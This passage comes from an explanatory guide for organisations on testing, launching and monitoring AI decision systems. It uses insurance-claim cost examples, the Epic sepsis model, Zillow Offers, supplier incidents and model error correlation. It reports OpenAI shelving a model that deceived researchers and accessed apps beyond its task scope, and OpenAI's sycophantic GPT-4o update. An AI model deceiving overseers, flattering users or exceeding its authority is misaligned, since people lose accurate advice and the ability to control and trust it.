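Labels matter just as much outside medicine. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes a hiring model trained on past candidates labelled good or not good. A manager buying such a model should ask who applied the labels and on what grounds. At the insurer, a claim may be labelled "valid" only because a clerk once paid it. In that case, 97% accuracy means 97% agreement with the clerks, including their mistakes.

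Engineers who build or adopt such systems tend to ask for repeatable results. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and insurance. Most described a trustworthy system as one that consistently does what it should and nothing else. A development lead in airline crew planning described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. If two answers in ten are wrong and nobody can tell which two, people have to check all ten, as they would with System A. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common this view is.

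Bosch and colleagues also found that organisations establish trust in different ways. Some measure outcomes in live use, while others test in stages, define an acceptable range of variation or restrict what the system can reach. Measuring outcomes works well when bad results show up quickly. An airline planner sees within hours that a crew is in the wrong city, but an insurer may never hear from a customer who accepts a wrong refusal. Insurers therefore have to get much of their evidence about claims decisions from tests before launch.

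### Why a supplier's figure may not transfer

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. McNemar's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that the model's information sheet listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

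Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the Epic Sepsis Model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, with alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still raised alerts on 18% of patients. Since 7% of the stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight patients with alerts had it.

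The model's AUROC of 63% means that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it in 63% of pairs. McNemar misreads this figure, which is easy to do, and writes that the model identified patients at risk "just 63 percent of the time". At the alert setting the researchers tested, the model identified about 33% of cases.

Epic disputed the findings, and part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that defining sepsis by billing codes alone was imprecise and of little clinical use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have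 contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses those orders can score well without giving the hospital any new information.

Michigan's result did not hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the same model produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

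Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

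Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. To compare the health systems, they found the score at which each would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
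|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time, testing confirmed the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the supplier, had reported, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the same alert threshold did not suit both Michigan and Emory. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's 14. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally and to silence repeat alerts.

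The last column matters too, because an owner has to ask which cases are missing from a figure. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If Michigan counted those patients as missed, its 60% would fall to about 42%. Unlike the deleted loan applicants, these patients were left out for a medical reason, but an owner still needs to know that they are missing.

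### What counts as wrong, and what it costs

The insurer's head of claims has to define a wrong decision before anyone runs a test, and can't leave this to a vendor without risking the problem of definition seen with Epic. The simplest definition is that a refusal is wrong if the policy covers the loss, whether or not the customer complains. Some cases need their own rule, such as a payment that is 50 euros too low, or a correct refusal with a false reason in the letter. An unnecessary referral is also a mistake, though it takes only some staff time.

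Next, the owner should decide how much each kind of error matters, or the builder will decide by assumption. At the company that Passi and Jackson studied, the subsidiary's technology chief wanted to catch every customer who was about to leave, and was willing to contact 2,700 people to reach 500 of them. The data scientists had tuned their models to avoid bothering loyal customers, which was also a sensible aim but calls for a different model.

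The insurer's system makes errors that cost 184,000 euros a month, but that figure means little without a comparison. Suppose the system also costs 30,000 euros a month to run, and staff would settle the same 8,000 claims at 20 euros each with fewer mistakes.

| Monthly cost in euros | Staff only | System |
|---|---|---|
| Handling 8,000 claims | 160,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong payments, at 400 each | 48,000 (120 errors) | 64,000 (160 errors) |
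| Wrong refusals, at 1,500 each | 60,000 (40 errors) | 120,000 (80 errors) |
| **Total** | **268,000** | **214,000** |

The system cuts the insurer's costs by 114,000 euros a month, but customers lose an extra 60,000 euros a month through wrong refusals, so the overall saving is 54,000 euros.

Having staff check every refusal before the letter goes out would remove most of the difficulty. Suppose the system refuses 800 claims a month, 80 of them wrongly. The checks would cost 16,000 euros. Even if staff caught only half of the wrong refusals, the checks would save customers 60,000 euros, which would bring customers' losses back to where they were with staff alone. On these figures, the insurer should let the system pay claims by itself but not refuse them.

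### Testing on local claims

The insurer needs to get the counts of 160 and 80 errors from a random sample of its own recent claims, not from a vendor's brochure. The sample should exclude claims that the vendor has seen or that were used to develop the model. Two experienced adjusters should decide each claim without knowing the system's answer, and a third can settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree on 6% of claims, the difference between 97% and 95% accuracy means little until the department has clarified its own rules.

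Past decisions are an easier source of answers, but they are unreliable for refusals. If a clerk refused a claim and the customer gave up, the file records the refusal, but nobody established whether it was right.

The sample also has to be large enough. In a test of 500 claims, the insurer's system would make about 15 errors, five of them wrong refusals. Wrong refusals are the most expensive kind of error, but the test measures them least precisely because there are so few. Five in 500 claims is consistent with a true figure of roughly 35 to 185 a month (a 95% confidence interval), which would cost customers about 50,000 to 280,000 euros.

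A better-designed sample helps more than a slightly bigger one. If the adjusters check 500 of the claims the system refuses, they should find about 50 wrong refusals. That narrows the estimated range to about 60 to 105 wrong refusals a month, for the same amount of work. They can then check a second sample, of claims the system pays, to measure wrong payments.

### What 500 clean cases still allow

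Some errors are so serious that the owner hopes to find none. For example, the head of claims might define a severe error as one that costs 20,000 euros or more, such as refusing a claim from a family whose house has burned down. A test of 500 random claims finds none, which sounds reassuring.

If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of 500 clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A clean test of 500 cases therefore rules out rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

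At 8,000 claims a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean 48 severe errors a month. At 20,000 euros each, they would cost 960,000 euros, more than five times the cost of all the errors in the original estimate. The true number may well be zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the upper limit to one severe error a month would take 24,000 clean cases.

The rule also assumes that the adjusters recognise every severe error they see and that the test claims resemble the live ones. A sample from June, for example, contains few claims for frozen pipes, however large it is.

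Few departments can check 24,000 claims by hand, so it makes sense to also limit how much each error can cost. If staff decide every claim above 5,000 euros, no single wrong decision by the system can cost more than that. The same 48 errors would then cost at most 240,000 euros. The owner still would not know how often the system fails badly, but the worst failures would cost much less.

### Running in parallel, setting limits and signing

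A parallel run provides many more cases. For a month or more, staff decide every claim as usual while the system's decisions go only to a log that staff do not see. Adjusters then review the claims on which staff and the system disagreed. If there are 400 such claims and each takes 20 euros to review, the review costs 8,000 euros. Hospitals in the second sepsis study did something similar after switching models. They kept calculating the old model's scores in the background so that researchers could compare the two models.

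A parallel run misses cases in which staff and the system make the same mistake, which is likely if the system learned from the staff's past decisions. Adjusters should therefore also review some of the cases where the two agree. A parallel run also doesn't show how people will react, because the system's decisions have no effect yet. Fraudsters can't learn to exploit it, and customers can't complain about its letters. Beginning live use with one type of claim or a small share of claims is safer.

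The owner then uses the results to set limits on which claims the system may decide, up to what amount and at what threshold, and to define what would make the insurer switch it off. The owner should fix the pass marks before the results arrive, because by then the launch date and budget will create pressure to accept weaker results. For instance, the head of claims might require the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of wrong refusals to be no higher than 10%. The system in this example would fail, because 50 errors in 500 refusals are consistent with a true error rate of almost 13%, and staff would continue to handle refusals.

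By signing off, the owner, not the builder, decides to accept the remaining errors on the insurer's behalf. The signed document should record the version tested, the results, the known weaknesses and the limits. It should also state which changes would require a new test and how staff will check the system after launch.

An engineer whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed described a team that did not meet that last condition. The team extended the abilities of an underwater vehicle worth 5 million dollars without repeating its test programme. In a trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The mistake did little harm because the stop worked and the trial took place in a controlled environment. A claims agent also needs to be tested again when it gets a new model or access to a new payment tool.

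### How teams test agents now

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and surveyed other practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, but the main results cover only the 86 about systems in live or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most percentages are based on far fewer answers.

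| Finding | Share | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| Another language model grades the output | 52% | The same 31 |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | The same 31 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| Core technical performance, including reliability, is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey respondents |
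| The team has no benchmark set of test tasks | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team uses a standard model without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |

Both abstracts of *Measuring Agents in Production* report that 74% of respondents depend mainly on human evaluation, which is 23 people out of 31. This can mislead, because the ICLR 2026 version gives the sample as 306 practitioners and the later ICML version gives it as 86. Many respondents also came through the researchers' own events and networks, so the figures describe keen builders better than they describe the industry.

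According to the interviews, so few teams have a benchmark because public test sets rarely fit a company's own work and experts need months to build a private one. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their purposes and found that human evaluation could not keep up with the volume. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed learned of mistakes by its insurance approval agent only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

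Without benchmarks, teams rely on user feedback and on A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. This suits a tool that drafts emails, but in claims handling it should come only after a parallel run, because it exposes real customers to errors the team hasn't yet found.

Using one language model to grade another is cheap, but the grader needs testing too. Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader also used human reviewers. Some sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. A telecoms architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues argued that one AI should write the code and a separate one its safeguards, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work.

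Most teams make up for weak tests by restricting the agent. Some agents can read data but not change it, and others work in a copy of the live system until their output passes a check. These limits are sensible, but a good record under close supervision is weak evidence of how an agent would perform without it. For the table of costs, the head of claims also needs a comparison of the agent with the software or people it might replace, which only 39% of survey respondents had made.

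### A release that OpenAI stopped

A launch procedure is useful only if it can stop a launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model due to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives a similar account, citing The New York Times. The model had been expected to improve greatly on its predecessor, especially at working without human help. That strength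 makes the faults worse, because an agent that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its authority before anyone notices.

OpenAI was deciding as a provider, and its tests could not cover any one customer's process. The insurer might face a smaller version of the same choice if a claims agent raises accuracy from 97% to 99% but makes a payment above its limit in one of 500 test cases. At that rate, 8,000 claims a month would lead to about 16 unauthorised payments a month. The head of claims should not sign off until the builder has put the limit into the payment software, where the agent cannot change it, and the adjusters have rerun the test.

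## How would an owner notice that a live system has got worse?

A launch test shows how one version of a system handled one set of cases. Drift is any later change in the cases, the world or the system that makes the test a poor guide to current performance. Suppose the insurer lets its system both pay and refuse claims, and the error rate starts at the 3% the insurer first measured. If the rate rises to 5%, the system makes 160 more mistakes a month. At an average of 767 euros each, those mistakes cost about 123,000 euros a month, and the head of claims may see no change on screen.

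### Four causes

Sometimes the cases a system handles change, as when a model tested on summer claims receives its first claims for frozen pipes in December. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a larger change of this kind. By spring 2025, people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than the company had seen a year earlier, and the company had not made this use a main focus of its safety work.

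The link between inputs and outcomes can change too, so that the same facts call for a different answer. The finance chief of the property company Zillow said in its *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that American house prices kept rising during 2021, but much more slowly. A house with the same rooms in the same street now had a different likely resale price. Similarly, a roofing invoice that an insurer would once have found suspiciously high may be ordinary after a jump in building costs.

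A supplier can change the model, or the software and computers that run it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of such changes going wrong.

Finally, people adapt to the system. Busy recruiters, for example, tended to leave the decision to the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied. An owner who counts how often staff disagree with such a system would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that it had become more accurate. Customers can adapt too. If staff examine every claim above 5,000 euros, some claimants may learn to ask for 4,900, so a cluster of claims just under the limit is worth checking.

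The remedy depends on the cause. Training a model on recent claims may help after a change in building costs, but it will not fix a fault in a supplier's servers.

### When the supplier changes something

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made its answers more flattering and more likely to encourage anger or impulsive decisions. The company's launch tests had generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

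By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Similarly, if an insurer tuned a claims agent on customer satisfaction, the agent could become too willing to approve claims, because customers are more satisfied when they are paid.

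A service can also get worse when nobody has updated the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third interfered with the choice of the next word.

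Users noticed that Claude had got worse before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from the usual ones until late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In a notice dated 12 September in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said it had identified the causes. It closed the incident on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault appeared.

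The average share of bad requests was a poor guide to what any one customer experienced. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others that month. Misrouting also differed by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a further case, from spring 2026, in which the underlying models again stayed the same. The company had altered the products around them:

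| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons, to shorten waiting times | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug then repeated at every turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Users of the programming tool Claude Code could raise the reasoning setting, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of other Claude products could not change it. Customers who called the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

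A department that calls a model directly, with its own instructions and settings, has fewer layers that somebody else can change. It should still log the model version, settings and instructions behind every decision, and rerun a stored set of claims every day. This test can miss rare faults. With 200 stored claims, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect fewer than two claims on average, compared with 32 for a fault that affects 16%.

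### How a better average can hide new failures

An update changes many answers at once, and the average shows only the net effect on errors. If a new version of the claims system corrects 140 of the old version's wrong payments but refuses 60 valid claims that the old version paid, the average shows only that there are 80 fewer errors.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 8,000 claims | 97% | 98% |
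| Wrong payments, at 400 euros each | 160 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals, at 1,500 euros each | 80 | 140 |
| **Monthly cost of errors in euros** | **184,000** | **218,000** |

Accuracy has gone up and so has the cost. The 60 customers could also reasonably complain, because the insurer used to decide claims like theirs correctly.

The owner needs a case-by-case comparison to find this damage before an update goes live. The builder runs both versions on stored claims with known answers and lists every claim that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the system uses a language model, some answers will change by chance, so the builder should also run the old version twice. If 12 answers in 1,000 differ between those two runs, 15 differences between the old and new versions mean little, but 60 need an explanation.

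The stored claims also have to be varied enough to reveal a decline. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep answers short and found no decline. It later removed instructions line by line, using a broader set of tests, and reported that one test showed a 3% drop.

### Has the mix of cases changed?

A lender may wait a year to learn whether its model still works. If it accepts 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over 12 months, it expects about five defaults, but it can count them only when the 12 months are over. Banks look for earlier warnings by checking whether current customers still resemble those in the data used to develop the model (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

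The usual measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases at launch with its share now. For each band, the calculation is:

(share now − share at launch) × ln(share now / share at launch)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is the sum over all bands. Suppose the insurer also has a model that scores each claim for risk of fraud:

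| Risk band | At launch | Now | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The products add up to about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. Calling this change "small" understates its effect, because the fraud team now has 75% more high-risk claims to investigate.

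The index doesn't show why the scores moved. Fraud may have increased, the insurer may have won a different sort of customer, or the measurement itself may have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's record for a marketing campaign, every applicant suddenly looks riskier even though nobody's finances have changed.

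The index also does not measure accuracy. If building costs rise and the model starts rejecting honest invoices, the error rate can double while the bands do not change. Two changes in the applicants can also cancel each other out and leave the scores stable. Analysts should therefore calculate the index for the main inputs as well as for the score.

The thresholds ignore sample size, which du Pisanie and colleagues consider a serious weakness. With 50 claims in three bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 roughly 8% of the time. With 8,000 claims, chance would almost never do so, and the owner would only have to decide whether the change matters.

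Another measure, the overlap, may be more useful when a manager and an analyst talk. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band, here 35%, 30% and 20%. The total is 85%, which means that 15% of the claims have moved to a different part of the scale.

### Has the error rate changed?

Measuring accuracy requires people to check decisions. Each month, adjusters can audit a random sample and plot the share of errors on a control chart, a graph with limits that mark how far the figure should move by chance. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual formula for the limits:

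*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the normal error rate and *n* is the number of audits. The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, so these are three-sigma limits. With a normal rate of 3% and 200 audits, sigma is 1.2 percentage points and the upper limit is 6.6%. With 1,000 audits, sigma is 0.54 points and the upper limit is 4.6%.

If the system's error rate rises to 5%, an average month's result stays well below the limit in the smaller audit and exceeds it in the larger one. Actual results vary around 5%, so the owner can also work out how long an alarm is likely to take:

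| Audits a month | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm each month at a true rate of 5% | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.6% | 13% | About 8 months |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 69% | 1 to 2 months |

The extra 800 audits cost 16,000 euros a month at 20 euros each. The extra errors cost 123,000 euros a month until someone notices them, so the larger audit is worth paying for unless such a rise is very unlikely.

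A department that cannot carry out 1,000 audits can add rules that flag patterns, such as several results in a row above the normal rate. These rules catch smaller changes but also raise more false alarms, according to NCSS's *P Charts*. The department can also combine several months' results, but this delays the warning.

The chart's normal rate should be the one the owner accepted at launch, because a rate recalculated from recent months will shift with a slow decline and hide it. Refusals also need their own sample, as they did before launch, and their own chart, because 200 random claims would include only about two wrong refusals.

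### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Outcomes analysis, the banks' term for comparing outputs with what later happened, works only if somebody learns what happened. The insurer learns of a wrong refusal only if the customer complains. If it wrongly refuses 80 claims a month and one in four of those customers complains, it receives 20 justified complaints. If wrong refusals then double to 160, but a more confidently worded refusal letter leads more customers to give up and only one in eight complains, the insurer still receives 20.

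A lender has a harder problem, because it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If its model becomes too strict, the default rate among accepted customers may well fall, so the lender's main measure of quality improves while it turns away people who would have repaid. A new model trained only on accepted customers learns little about the people the old one rejected.

The insurer can get the missing information by having adjusters decide a sample of refused claims again. A reviewer can't do the same for a refused loan, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender can instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would narrowly have rejected and see whether they repay. If it makes 100 such loans, and 15 borrowers default at a loss of 2,000 euros each, the experiment costs 30,000 euros before counting the interest from the other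 85. It also leaves some people with debts they can't repay, so the sample should stay close to the approval threshold.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow had both problems. Through Zillow Offers, it bought homes, renovated them and resold them, so it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It learned whether a forecast was right only when the home sold, and it could not resell a home whose owner had turned down its offer. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on the earnings call that about 90% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer did not sell to Zillow. Owners are presumably more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so Zillow probably bought a disproportionate share of the homes it had overvalued.

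Zillow set a limit in advance: its average result on the homes it sold was supposed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. In the second quarter of 2021, the result was 5.76 percentage points above breakeven. Homes were selling for much more than Zillow had forecast, which was good for profits but also showed that the forecasts were off by much more than the company had planned for.

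By then Zillow was buying homes faster. Allen Parker, its finance chief, said it had decided to do so after a strong first quarter, while its forecasts were not keeping up with rising prices. Then price growth slowed, and the company found it had agreed to pay too much. In the price range where Zillow seemed most active, annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Shortages of renovation workers delayed resales, so forecasts had to cover a longer period.

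On 18 October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing its backlog. On 2 November its board decided to close the business, with the loss of about a quarter of the company's jobs. Zillow (2021) announced that day that it had written down the value of its homes by about 304 million dollars and expected to lose another 240 to 265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists write-downs of 407.9 million dollars for the whole year. At the end of December, more than two months after the pause, the company was still under contract to buy homes worth 108.7 million dollars.

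Barton said that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. But the business had to become much larger to make a steady profit, and he thought that at that size, errors like those of 2021 would probably endanger the whole company at some point. A better model might have reduced that risk, but it was up to the board to decide whether to accept it.

Redfin bought more cautiously than Zillow in the same market. It anticipated the slowdown in price growth and began lowering its offers in March 2021, and by June it assumed that homes would lose value before it could list them. Its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price, according to RealTrends (2021). Redfin sold only 388 homes that quarter, so its record does not prove that the approach would have worked at Zillow's size.

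### Limits for pausing, rolling back and restarting

Zillow's limit applied in both directions, but the company sped up after a result far above it. An owner needs to decide in advance what happens when a figure crosses a limit, even when the result looks good.

The costs suggest where the insurer's limit should be. Staff alone would cost 268,000 euros a month, including their mistakes. The system costs 30,000 euros to run plus 767 euros per error, so it loses its advantage at about 310 errors a month, or 3.9% of claims. That is lower than the 4.6% limit on the control chart with 1,000 audits. A result between the two might still be chance, but if it is real, the insurer would be better off without the system. It therefore makes sense to investigate at 3.9% and act at 4.6%:

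| Signal, with 1,000 audits a month | Response |
|---|---|
| Stability index above 0.1, or error rate above 3.9% | Look for the cause within a week and audit more claims |
| Error rate above 4.6%, or above 3.9% two months running | Pause automatic refusals |
| Error rate below 1.4%, the chart's lower limit | Check whether the auditors have started copying the system's answers |
| A payment above the system's authority | Stop all automatic payments the same day |
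| An update breaks clearly more stored claims than a rerun of the old version | Roll back the update |

If nothing has changed, the 3.9% rule will trigger a needless investigation about once every two years, which seems a fair price.

If the owner pauses the system, staff have to take over its work. They already handle 2,000 claims a month, and a complete pause would give them 10,000. Pausing only the refusals would add about 800 and deal with the most expensive errors first. The owner should also name a deputy who can order a pause, since problems can arise outside working hours, as when OpenAI had to act on a Sunday night.

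Rolling back to an earlier version helps when an update caused the trouble, but not when the claims or building costs have changed. The earlier version must also still exist. ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI to restore the old GPT-4o, so a buyer should ask how long a supplier keeps old versions available and how much notice it gives before changing one. For any change that might make its models' work worse, Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before it reaches everyone. The insurer can likewise try each update on 5% of claims first.

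An owner should know what caused the problem before restarting the system. A better audit result the next month is not enough, because a more ordinary month tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nobody has fixed anything. The repaired system should pass the stored tests and a new set of recent claims, including the kind that went wrong, and then run alongside staff before it decides anything. Zillow stopped buying homes in early 2020 because of the pandemic and was buying again in all the paused markets by early August, with new safety procedures. In 2021 it had no comparable reason to think that the cause had gone away.

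A pause or rollback leaves earlier decisions in place. If the last sound audit was in May and the pause came at the end of July, staff should reopen the refusals from June and July. At 800 refusals a month and 20 euros a check, that costs 32,000 euros. If the log shows that the trouble began with an update on 10 July, they can start from that date and check fewer than half as many.

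## What must be visible when an organisation runs many systems?

A large insurer may run dozens of automated systems. One reads invoices, another scores claims for fraud, a third pays or refuses claims, and a fourth summarises complaints. Different managers usually approve these systems at different times, judging each by its own tests. Even if every approval is sound, the connections between the systems can create a risk that nobody has examined.

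### What separate approvals miss

Suppose the fraud check and the claims system both look up addresses in the same customer database, and an error in merging records gives 3,000 customers the wrong address. The fraud check marks their claims as suspicious and the claims system refuses them. Staff may take the agreement as confirmation, although both results come from the same data error.

When one system feeds another, an improvement in the first can damage the second. The insurer's invoice reader might leave the amount blank when a photograph is blurred, so that staff handle the claim. A new version enters its best guess instead. Its owner is pleased because it reads more invoices correctly, but the claims system now uses those guesses to settle claims that staff used to check.

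A shared supplier makes simultaneous failure far more likely. If four systems are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all four will be down together for about one hour in 100 million. If the outages all come from a language model they share, the four will be down together 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month. Emergency plans can also clash. For example, the claims department and the complaints team may each plan to borrow ten people from the other.

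People also find new uses for a system they already have. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, University of Oxford law faculty blog, July 2026) gives the example of a model that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank or screen them. The approval, documentation and risk register entry remain in order, but they describe the original use.

### Two fraud checks that miss the same claims

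The insurer receives, say, 1,000 fraudulent claims a year and runs two fraud checks on each. Each check misses 5% of the fraud, or 50 claims. How many get past both depends on whether the two checks miss the same ones:

| | Misses are independent | Second check misses 60% of what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first check | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, caught by the second | 47 or 48 | 20 |
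| Missed by both | 2 or 3 | 30 |
| Loss at 400 euros a claim | About 1,000 euros | 12,000 euros |
| Loss that the second check prevents | About 19,000 euros | 8,000 euros |

If the second check costs 10,000 euros a year, it is worth buying only in the first case. Neither vendor's test report would show which case applies, because each check catches 95% of fraud when tested alone.

To find out, the insurer has to run both checks on the same claims. With 200 known frauds, each check should miss about ten. If the checks were independent, both would miss the same fraud in about one case in 400, so three or more joint misses would occur about 1% of the time. With the overlap in the table, both checks would miss about six of the 200.

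If the 200 frauds come from the insurer's files, most are there because one of the checks caught them, and the frauds that both checks missed are the least likely to be on file. The test would then make the checks look more independent than they are. The insurer should instead use frauds that came to light in other ways, such as random audits and tip-offs.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

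*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that two language models provide independent opinions, even if they come from different companies. For its multiple-choice tests, the study took the questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. If a question has four options, two models that picked among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Measuring agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right.

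Kim and colleagues found that the models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models that were individually accurate and between models with the same developer or base architecture. They suggest that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. An insurer that replaces both of its checks with the two best models on the market could therefore have fewer misses in each check but a larger share of misses common to both.

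The study's main measure is how closely two models' answers agree when both are wrong. It does not supply the 60% in the fraud example, because a check can miss a fraud in only one way and the insurer needs to know how often both checks miss it. Kim and colleagues got similar results from other measures, including agreement when at least one model was wrong. They also point out that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and some questions are harder, so part of the agreement may come from the questions.

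The right remedy for the insurer depends on the cause. If two models miss the same problems because they have the same developer, changing one supplier may help. If they miss a forged invoice because the forgery is very good, another model that reads the same invoice will probably miss it too, and a phone call to the roofer would be a better second check.

Teams that use one model to grade another's work have the same problem. In Pan and colleagues' survey, about half of the respondents who answered the question on this practice said they used it. A grader that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent will approve them, so the team's measured error rate will be lower than the true rate.

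### The US bank guidance of April 2026

Banks have managed large collections of models for longer than most organisations, and their regulators have published guidance on good practice. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2. It distinguishes a sound model from sound use of that model, and several of its other ideas apply directly to the insurer.

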